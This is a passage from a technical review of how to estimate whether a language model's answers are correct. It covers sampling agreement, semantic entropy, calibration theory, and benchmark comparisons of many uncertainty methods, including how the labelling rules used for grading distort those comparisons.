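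*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) proves the pair bound for programs that language models write. It defines a model's "incoherence" on a task as the probability that two independently generated programs return different outputs for a random input, and shows that incoherence is at most twice the error rate. A model that always writes correct programs for a task therefore never triggers a false alarm. Code suits this proof because a computer can run both programs and compare the outputs exactly.

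When answers are text, mistakes in comparing them can break the bound. Suppose a third of the 1890 answers read "July 1890" and the entailment model puts them in their own cluster. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the largest-cluster bound rises to 0.6. If the railway did arrive in July 1890, only 40% of answers are wrong, so the bound is too high. The pair bound can be corrected for such splits. If f is the probability that two draws are both correct but land in different clusters, then D ≤ 2e + f. Here D is 0.70 and f is 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the corrected minimum is (0.70 − 0.16) / 2 = 0.27, the same as before the split.

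Neither bound holds for questions with several right answers. The four cities on the Danube also had shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the sampled answers. The bounds would give minimum error rates of 0.35 and 0.6, but every answer was correct.

Even when the bounds hold, they apply to a randomly drawn answer, not to the majority answer. Suppose the model answers 1890 in 60% of draws and 1889 in 30%. The majority answer in a large sample will almost always be 1890, so it will almost always be right if 1890 is correct and wrong if 1889 is correct. A single draw will be wrong 40% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. The bounds also don't cover an answer generated at a different temperature from the samples.

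### No maximum

When all samples agree, both bounds are zero, so they exclude no error rate. The second Skagen model, which always answers 1890, has an error rate of either 0 or 100% on that question. Across a hundred questions with complete agreement, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. No formula that uses only the samples can narrow this range, because the text is the same whether the answers are right or wrong.

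Valentin and colleagues found that agreement among programs lowered the expected error but left a substantial part of it. They tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task. On tasks where they saw no disagreement, a randomly chosen program still gave a wrong output 19% of the time on one set and 5% on the other, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

Setting a maximum on the error rate requires information from outside the samples. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) derives one from the model's average loss, where the loss on a question is −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct meaning. Suppose one cluster has at least 95% of the probability on 60% of questions, and the average loss over all questions is 0.5. When such a cluster is wrong, the correct meaning has at most 5% of the probability, so the loss is at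 least −ln 0.05 = 3.0. These errors can therefore make up at most 0.5 / 3.0 = 17% of all questions, or 28% of those where one cluster has at least 95%.

This explains why agreement tends to be a good sign in an accurate model, but users can't calculate the average loss without the correct answers, and if they had those, they could count the errors directly. The limit is also weak for a model that makes a few very firm errors. If the correct meaning has a probability of one in a million on a tenth of the questions, those questions alone bring the average loss to 1.4, and the limit rises from 28% to 77%.

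The conference paper *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure a model's internal consistency and not its correctness, and so miss answers that are stable but wrong. This is a fair description of agreement but goes too far for disagreement, because when a question has only one correct answer, conflicting answers prove that some are wrong.

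### When agreement should match accuracy

Many sampling methods assume that an answer is more likely to be correct if it resembles the other samples. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three mathematical statements and tested them on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. They found that the hypothesis commonly held, though it is a weaker property than calibration.

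Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate, on average, when the networks' combined predictions are calibrated across all classes. This holds whatever source of randomness makes the networks differ. The researchers also tested pairs of image classifiers trained on the same images with different random seeds. Two networks that each have error rate e can disagree on anything from none of the images to a fraction 2e of them, but the measured disagreement was close to e.

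The same algebra works for samples from a language model. Suppose many questions have probabilities split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three clusters are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A random draw is right with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so its error rate is 0.54, which equals D and is twice the pair bound. The majority answer is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues showed that when calibration is imperfect, the degree of miscalibration limits the gap between disagreement and error. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) restates this result.

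Language models may not be calibrated in this way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of calibration for base models, meaning models before post-training, that covers only the largest cluster. In the paper, a model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest cluster has 70% probability, that cluster is right 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability.

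Developers train a base model to minimise cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the text that actually follows. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its largest cluster of answers has 70% of the probability. Multiplying the probability of every wording in that cluster by 0.643, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would bring the cluster down to 60% and lower the average loss by 0.023 nats per question. If this adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it.

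In general, the adjustment changes the probability p(z) of an answer text z to

p′(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(τ(c)) if z is in the largest cluster, and p′(z) ∝ p(z) otherwise

where c is the largest cluster's probability and τ is any function of c with values between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this form lowers its loss.

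The rest of the argument has weaker support. It assumes that training has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which is a much weaker assumption than that the model is as good as possible. It also requires the adjustment to be easy to carry out one token at a time. An answer about Australia's capital may begin with "The" or "It's", so to make "Canberra" less likely overall, the model has to adjust the probability of each first token according to the answers it tends to lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this if it is given the probability, at every point in the text, that the answer will end in the majority meaning. The model therefore has to be able to predict its own answer before writing it, but does not have to predict the correct one.

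The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

More than 650 experiments tested the theory on open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments used two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of factual questions, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases, whether they replied in a word or a full sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

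Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by training small add-ons for five base models to predict, from a mathematics question alone, how each model's final answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the model also tended to be poorly calibrated. Most of these cases involved written-out reasoning. This supports the theory, although the comparison has only 15 data points, from one model family and one question set.

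### What post-training and reasoning change

The theory predicts calibration only for training with cross-entropy loss, but much post-training instead rewards good answers. Suppose a calibrated model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training gives one point for each correct answer. Sampling in those proportions scores 0.46 points on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.6. Training for reward therefore favours complete agreement between samples, even though the answer is still wrong 40% of the time. Cross-entropy loss discourages this because it becomes very large when the model gives the correct answer almost no probability.

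Real post-training is more complicated, but the test results are consistent with the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. They also compared three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy loss were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further on preferences between answers, using direct preference optimisation, was much less well calibrated. Tomov and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on questions with several right answers and found that, in most cases, a model's answers to a question all had the same meaning.

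The reward may also favour confident answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that the models that score answers during training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Overconfidence is not inevitable, however. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a second reward that trains a model so that agreement among its samples tracks correctness.

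Reasoning also breaks the mechanism. If a model needs several steps to solve a problem, it cannot predict its final answer before it starts, so it cannot adjust its first tokens to match. The model can then be underconfident or overconfident. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, because their majority answer was almost always right but often had only a weak majority. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

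Leading closed models have had post-training and usually reason before they answer, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to be calibrated, though it doesn't rule it out. When eight of ten samples agree, their answer might be almost certainly correct on one kind of question and much less likely to be on another. The only way to tell is to test the model on questions with known answers.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

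Calibration also becomes harder to define when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues handle this case by comparing the model's distribution p with a reference distribution p* of correct answers:

−Σ p*ₖ ln pₖ = −Σ p*ₖ ln p*ₖ + Σ p*ₖ ln (p*ₖ / pₖ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the spread among the correct answers. The last term, the epistemic part, measures how far the model's distribution is from the reference. With a single correct answer, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. For the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 split, the epistemic part is then at least −ln 0.6 = 0.51, which is the largest-cluster bound on a logarithmic scale.

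When more than one answer can be correct, the samples no longer limit how large the epistemic part can be. If the reference distribution matches the model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the epistemic part is zero. If only the third answer is correct, it is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The model's samples look the same in both cases, so any formula computed from them, including a better measure of dispersion, gives the same score. Tomov and colleagues prove that every distribution has this problem.

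To test the consequences, they took two existing sets of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded each question to ask for only one. They estimated the reference distribution by counting the Wikipedia passages that state each answer. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They then measured how well each score ranked the questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. Across six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA.

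Results for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model show the two kinds of question moving in opposite directions:

| Parameters | Semantic entropy on TriviaQA | Semantic entropy on MAQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often give varied answers because they haven't learned any of the correct ones, so high entropy still indicates a lack of knowledge. In a larger model, high entropy may instead occur because the model has learned several correct answers.

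These results depend on a demanding definition of knowledge, under which a model's answers must match the reference distribution. Suppose that distribution is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the Danube question, and a model always answers Vienna. Every answer is correct, but the epistemic part is about 1.5 nats if the three missing cities are each given a probability of 0.01, the floor that Tomov and colleagues use. Scores near 0.5 therefore show that entropy fails to detect a mismatch between distributions, but it may still detect wrong answers. The underlying problem remains even if knowledge only requires correct answers, as the matching shares for the Danube and Skagen questions showed.

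### Putting the model's own answers in the prompt

Samples alone cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance, so in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues also change the prompt. Sharma and David (2025), who adapted the method to code in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe it as asking the model repeatedly and including its earlier answers in each new prompt. If the new answer depends strongly on the earlier ones, the model probably lacks the relevant knowledge.

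In a version with two rounds, the user draws an answer a, writes a prompt that mentions a as a possible answer, asks the question again and draws an answer b. The score is the mutual information between the two answers:

I = Σ p(a) p(b | a) ln [ p(b | a) / p(b) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of meanings, and p(b) is the probability of b averaged over all first answers. If mentioning Vienna leaves the distribution over Danube cities unchanged, p(b | a) equals p(b) and the score is zero. If the first Skagen model repeats the suggested year half the time and otherwise answers as before, its score is 0.20 nats. The score would rise to 0.90 nats, the model's full entropy, if it always repeated the suggestion.

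The test assumes that a suggestion changes a model's answers only when the model hasn't learned the correct ones. But the answers of a model that has learned them may still depend on the suggestion. The model may copy it because it tends to agree with users, or it may avoid repeating an answer already in the prompt, so that mentioning Vienna makes Budapest more likely. A model whose answers don't change with suggestions scores zero whether or not it has learned the correct ones. Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when the prompt conflicts with what they have learned.

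In their tests, the method did no better overall than semantic entropy. It scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA. They used only ten samples, and their reference distribution has the weakness described above, but Yadkori and colleagues designed the method for this kind of ambiguity.

Mutual information cannot detect a self-consistent error either, because it never exceeds the entropy of the first answers. A model that always answers 1890 therefore scores zero. Tomov and colleagues calculated p(b | a) from token probabilities, which the newest closed models do not return. A user could estimate it by counting answers instead, but ten first answers with ten follow-ups each would take 110 requests.

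### What an outside user can check

| Assumption | What depends on it | Can an outside user check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question has one correct meaning | Both minimum error rates | Usually, by reading the question |
| The comparison step groups answers correctly | Both minimum error rates | Yes, by reading the samples |
| All samples come from the same distribution | Both minimum error rates | Only in part |
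| The largest cluster's share matches its accuracy | Treating agreement as a probability | Only on questions with known answers |
| Training removed every easily learned miscalibration | The theory of semantic calibration | No |
| Suggestions sway a model only when it lacks knowledge | The iterated-prompt test | Only in part |

A user can keep the prompt and settings fixed and send each request in a new conversation, but must trust the provider not to switch models, change hidden settings or reuse a stored reply. Reused replies are particularly misleading because they look like agreement.

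The effect of suggestions is easier to test. The user can choose questions that the model reliably answers correctly, put a wrong answer in the prompt, and count how often the model adopts it. If the model often does, the iterated-prompt test measures deference as well as ignorance. Even if the model rarely adopts the wrong answer, the user still has to assume that it behaves the same way on questions whose answers are unknown.

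Users of a closed model mostly cannot apply the theory of semantic calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues can test whether a model predicts its own answers without knowing the correct ones, but the test involves training an add-on, which requires the model's weights. Users without the weights can only measure calibration directly on labelled questions, and the result may not hold for other questions. In Nakkiran and colleagues' mathematics results, instruction-tuned reasoning models were underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on harder ones. The labelled questions therefore need to match the intended use in difficulty as well as subject.

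## Benchmark tests on questions with known answers

A benchmark test of a dispersion score starts from questions with reference answers. The model answers each question once, and a program or a second language model compares the answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong. The researcher then draws more samples for the same question, computes the dispersion score, and measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, usually by AUROC. A faulty labelling rule can make a useless score look good.

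### The 2023 and 2024 results

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 biographies that GPT-3 wrote. Human readers checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Each method was scored on finding the false sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that really are false. Ranking the sentences at random would score 73. The version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a language model to check each sentence scored 93.4, and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83.2. At finding the true sentences, where a random ranking would score 27, the prompting version scored 67.1.

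Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2024 on trivia, web search queries, questions about Wikipedia passages, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. They ran six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on each question set, for 30 combinations in total. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Grouping by meaning raised the average AUROC by about 0.1 on these models.

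### Twenty-four methods on the same questions

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods under the same conditions. They tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model (4 and 30 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three of the four question sets, TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA, call for free-text answers, and HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. The fourth, TruthfulQA, was multiple choice. They evaluated each method on 500 questions per set and kept another 50 for tuning. Methods that need repeated answers got five samples at temperature 1. GPT-5.1 graded the free-text answers against the references.

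The eleven methods that score dispersion had AUROCs from 0.756 to 0.783 on the free-text questions, averaged over all four models. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored highest, with the degree score, kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbour entropy within 0.003 of it. Semantic entropy averaged 0.761 and embedding distance 0.765. Wang and Zhang suggest that embeddings do worse because they miss conflicts over a single name or date.

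The differences among the top four scores are too small to distinguish them from noise. An AUROC from 500 questions has a standard error of about 0.02, and averaging over twelve pairs of model and question set reduces it to roughly 0.01. Semantic entropy may also have scored lower because five answers can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes, so many questions get the same entropy.

Four other methods ask the model to state its confidence. The simplest has the model reason, answer and then give a number. Another asks for two candidate answers with a probability for each. A third, the verbalised probability distribution, asks for several candidates plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. The last converts phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers. Wang and Zhang tested each method with one sample per question and with results averaged over five samples.

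| How the model states its confidence | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, averaged over five |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases converted to numbers | 0.698 | 0.790 |
| One number after reasoning | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| Two candidates with probabilities | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| Full distribution over candidates | 0.771 | 0.825 |

A single stated confidence mostly did worse than dispersion, but the average of five did better than every dispersion score. That average also reflects agreement, so the improvement can't be credited to stated confidence alone. Wang and Zhang average the confidences within each meaning cluster and return an answer from the cluster with the highest average. They note that even a few inconsistent answers can noticeably lower the result. They graded the dispersion scores on different, low-temperature answers, though accuracy was about 70% in both cases. A user who already draws five samples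 can rank answers better by also asking for a confidence in each one than by using agreement alone.

Hybrid methods combine such signals on purpose. The highest average AUROC in the comparison, 0.826, belongs to SteerConf, which asks the same question under prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. Its score multiplies three quantities: the mean stated confidence μ, the share of prompts that produced the most common answer, and a steadiness term

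1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the confidences. Suppose five prompts yield confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 0.7, the steadiness term is 0.75 and the share is 0.8, for a score of 0.42. Even if all five answers agreed, the score would be only 0.53. Multiplying three numbers below 1 pushes the result down, which does no harm to a ranking but can ruin calibration.

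A model may state high confidence in two answers that cannot both be right. DiNCo, which averaged 0.817, corrects for this. If the model gives its own answer 0.9 and an incompatible rival 0.8, DiNCo divides 0.9 by their sum and gets 0.53. It then averages this with the agreement among samples. A simpler hybrid, BSDetector, gives agreement a weight of 0.7 and the model's judgment of its own answer (correct, incorrect or not sure) a weight of 0.3. It averaged 0.776, no better than dispersion alone, so combining signals doesn't always help. The more successful methods make the model weigh rival answers, or check whether its confidence holds when the prompt changes.

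SteerConf's lead over the averaged distribution is 0.001, too small to matter. Methods that compare reasoning chains or run debates between several copies of a model generally did worse, at 0.698 to 0.787. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because valid reasoning chains differ too much in their steps, and because the majority in a debate can lead a correct minority to change its answer.

Dispersion did worst on multiple choice. Semantic entropy, the only pure dispersion score that Wang and Zhang tested on TruthfulQA, averaged 0.692, possibly because a model can repeat the misconceptions behind the questions in every sample. The average of five stated confidences reached 0.848 with two candidates and 0.844 with a full distribution. T3 did slightly better, at 0.858. It has the model write an argument for every option, then puts all the arguments into one prompt that asks for the most likely answers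 and their probabilities.

### The results for GPT-5-mini

GPT-5-mini is the only one of the four models with private weights. Its results differ enough from the overall averages to need a separate table.

| Score on GPT-5-mini | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Degree score | 0.740 | 0.780 | 0.717 | 0.746 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.724 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.750 |
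| Agreement across reworded questions (SPUQ) | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.716 | 0.769 |
| SteerConf | 0.773 | 0.836 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| DiNCo | 0.780 | 0.834 | 0.795 | 0.803 |
| Stated distribution, one answer | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.817 |
| Stated distribution, averaged over five | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.809 |
| Two stated candidates, averaged over five | 0.845 | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.831 |

Asking GPT-5-mini once to state a probability distribution ranked answers better than any dispersion score computed from five samples. Of the eleven dispersion scores, SPUQ had the highest mean and semantic entropy had the lowest. Wang and Zhang suggest that the model varies its wording more between samples, which would weaken methods that rely on similarity.

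The CoQA results are weak evidence because GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of those questions correctly, so each AUROC depends on some 25 wrong answers and has a standard error of about 0.05. The drop from 0.803 to 0.727 when Wang and Zhang averaged the stated distribution could be partly chance. CoQA also shows that ranking and calibration can differ widely. SteerConf's answers were 96% correct there, but its scores averaged only about 0.52, giving a calibration error of 0.44. Wang and Zhang think the model lowered its confidence too much in response to the most cautious prompt.

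Wang and Zhang also report a temperature of 0.1 for all runs without repeated sampling and mention no exception for GPT-5-mini. However, the older GPT-5 models reject requests that include a temperature, so this setting probably never reached GPT-5-mini. Their code, or a service between that code and OpenAI, may have removed it from the requests.

If so, the graded answer was another draw at the default setting. A low-temperature answer usually comes from the largest cluster, but a default draw comes from a cluster holding 60% of the probability only 60% of the time. SelfCheckGPT's score reflects whether the graded answer belongs to a minority cluster, but semantic entropy does not. SelfCheckGPT leads semantic entropy by 0.033 on GPT-5-mini and by 0.022 over all four models. The larger lead on GPT-5-mini fits this explanation, but the difference is too small to confirm it. Users of current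 closed models also get their answers as default draws, so a score tied to the answer they intend to use is safer.

### Whether frequency matches accuracy

Other experiments test calibration by comparing how often an answer appears among the samples with how often it is right. OpenAI ran an early large test in 2024 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It asked models each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model tested. Frequency and accuracy roughly matched for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but smaller models' frequent answers were right less often than their frequency implied.

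*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests to long scientific and mathematical answers. It used 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models, with ten samples per prompt, on seven question sets ranging from simple recall to graduate-level science. Responses to the hardest set averaged 2,403 tokens. The frequency of a final answer among the samples tracked accuracy well across model families. Stated confidence did not, because instruction-tuned models reported the same few high values regardless of the answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models were a partial exception on hard questions.

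Two features of the design make this result look better than it might be elsewhere. First, the models judged each of the four multiple-choice options separately as correct or incorrect, and agreement refers to those judgements. A model that consistently rejected all four options would be right three times out of four. Second, the main summary figure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if confidence were always 20 points too high. However, Müller and colleagues publish calibration plots, which would show such a shift, and the first problem doesn't affect their arithmetic questions, which have no options to judge.

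Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found agreement to be much less well calibrated in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They used 1,500 SimpleQA questions, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, and 16 samples at temperature 0.5. The share of samples that agreed with an answer had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.559 for stated confidence. Its calibration error was 0.251, against 0.778 for stated confidence, in a version of the measure that squares the gaps before averaging them. The low temperature may have contributed to agreement's calibration error by raising the share of the leading answer. The AUROC is not comparable with Wang and Zhang's either, because Matta and colleagues scored every sampled answer, so ranking the majority answer above minority answers to the same question can raise the AUROC.

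Matta and colleagues also checked whether agreement behaves like a probability. A two-step question cannot be easier than its second step with the first step's answer supplied. But on 31% of two-step questions, the largest share of agreeing samples was higher for the full question than for the second step alone. They interpreted this as incoherence in the model, but chance could produce much of it. If the true share were 0.8 for both versions, two independent sets of 16 samples would give the full question a higher share about 41% of the time.

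The consistency hypothesis is the weaker claim that similarity to other samples is a sign of correctness. Xiao and colleagues formulated three versions of it and consider one, Sim-Any, the most useful in practice. They used Sim-Any to derive confidence scores that combine the similarities between samples and need no labelled data. These scores could outperform the closest existing methods.

### Turning a score into a probability

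A researcher can correct poor calibration using a set of questions with known answers. The researcher computes the dispersion score for each question, records how often answers with that score were correct, and uses that accuracy as the probability that a new answer with the same score is correct. Accuracy estimates are erratic when few questions share a score, so the fit usually requires that the probability never fall as agreement between samples rises. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses isotonic regression, which enforces this rule by merging neighbouring score groups that break it.

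| Largest share | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 or less | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Answers with a share of 0.9 were right less often than those with 0.8, so the regression pools the two groups and gives both their combined accuracy of 67 out of 100. A new answer on which all ten samples agree gets a probability of 0.85. The table also gives the selective accuracy, the accuracy among answers at or above a threshold. Accepting only unanimous answers gives 85% accuracy on half the questions, and accepting all answers with a share of at least 0.8 gives 79% on three quarters of them.

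The fitted probabilities are also estimates. With 200 unanimous answers, the estimate of 0.85 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 percentage points. Wang and Zhang had only 50 questions for tuning, and if half of them were unanimous, the margin would be about 14 points. Their calibration errors for dispersion scores, which averaged 0.12 to 0.21, therefore partly reflect the rough conversion of scores into probabilities, and they treat these figures as secondary. The five-sample average of the stated distribution had the lowest average error, 0.086, and needed no conversion.

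The conversion still gives the 30 unanimous wrong answers in the table the same probability as the 170 unanimous right ones. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a way to tell such answers apart. For each new question, the method finds the 20 most similar labelled questions and notes which of them the model answered correctly. A logistic regression or random forest classifier then combines this record with the dispersion scores to predict whether the new answer is right. Two unanimous answers can now get different probabilities, for example if the model was right on 19 of 20 similar chemistry questions but only 6 of 20 similar questions about minor sports awards.

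The tests covered three sizes of GPT-4.1, a closed model, with one answer at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1 per question. The table below gives the results for the largest model. The dispersion column shows the best of three scores: semantic entropy, a graph score and kernel language entropy.

| Question set | Format | Stated confidence | Dispersion | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
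| SimpleQA | Free text | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| Natural Questions | Free text | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| SciQ | Multiple choice | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 |

Dispersion was clearly better than stated confidence on SimpleQA and clearly worse on multiple choice, as in Wang and Zhang's results for semantic entropy. The exception was the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, on CommonsenseQA, where dispersion scored 0.693 and stated confidence scored 0.626. Listing the options limits how much the sampled answers can differ, so a model that is guessing may still pick the same letter each time.

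The classifier had the highest AUROC in eleven of the twelve pairs of model and question set. Mbacke and colleagues also trained it without the dispersion scores, so that it needed only one answer per question and not the 20 extra samples. For the largest model, this lowered the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.667 on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, but only from 0.911 to 0.894 on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

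The classifier also corrected calibration where a simpler method failed. On SimpleQA, the largest model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.325. Temperature scaling, a standard repair, converts each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant fitted on labelled data, and converts back. It reduced the error only to 0.183, while the classifier reduced it to 0.040. Dividing by a positive constant can move a stated 90% towards 50% but never below it, so the method can't correct a model that is confident on questions it mostly gets wrong. (This temperature has nothing to do with the sampling setting, though the formula is similar.)

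Bhattacharjya and colleagues likewise trained confidence models on small labelled sets, using the similarities between samples as inputs. Their scores were better calibrated than those of their baselines on questions, summaries and database queries. All these corrections depend on labelled questions that resemble the new ones.

### Errors in the labels

Many benchmarks mark an answer correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. A common rule, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. Its F1 score combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers. Suppose the reference is "1890" and an answer needs an F1 of at least 0.3 to be marked correct. The answer "1890" scores 1. "The railway reached Skagen in 1890" is also correct, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and is marked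 wrong. If the reference were "20 July 1890", the wrong answer "20 July 1891" would score 0.67 and be marked correct.

Random labelling errors do limited damage. Suppose a fraction a of the answers labelled right are actually wrong, a fraction b of those labelled wrong are actually right, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

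With 10% errors of each kind, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of the methods stays the same.

The ranking of uncertainty scores can change when a score and the labelling rule share a bias. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that a shared bias systematically distorts AUROC, and show that answer length has this effect in practice. A score based on the probability of the whole answer treats long answers as uncertain, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Word-overlap rules also tend to mark long answers wrong, so part of the score's apparent ability to predict errors comes from predicting length.

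One study compared eight uncertainty methods on four question sets and four models, using seven rules for labelling answers as correct. The ranking of the methods changed with the rule. Using the answer's length as the uncertainty score was competitive under word-overlap and embedding rules, but it ranked last under rules that use a language model as judge. The judges also agreed best with human annotators, in a check where four people labelled each of 450 answers. Dispersion scores that only count clusters avoid the length bias that comes from token probabilities, but they may still be biased by length because longer answers contain more details that can split a cluster.

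Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on semantic entropy directly in *The Illusion of Progress*, using ten samples from each of two small open-weight models.

| Model and question set | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with a model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 0.707 | 0.705 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.832 |
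| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Mistral 7B, SQuAD | 0.784 | 0.701 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.726 | 0.707 |

Word-overlap labels inflated semantic entropy's score by about 0.07 on average for Mistral and slightly understated it for Llama. The scores of other methods changed much more. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the score for perplexity, which is computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%.

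In a human check of 200 Mistral answers, about 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by the model judge. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both should do better on ordinary answers. Still, about a quarter of the judge's flags on these hard cases were mistaken, so it can't be treated as a neutral standard. Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge and a model's stated confidence might also share subtler biases, such as a preference for a certain writing style. Wang and Zhang used both a judge and stated confidence, and their judge, GPT-5.1, comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini. However, their judge had the reference answer, which leaves less room for style to affect its decisions.

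Janiak and colleagues report that simple measures of length match or beat semantic entropy, but Santilli and colleagues found length useless when a model graded the answers. This apparent conflict may arise because Santilli and colleagues used the length of the graded answer, while Janiak and colleagues also used the standard deviation of answer length. That standard deviation is a crude measure of dispersion if a model sometimes replies with a bare year and sometimes with a hedged paragraph.

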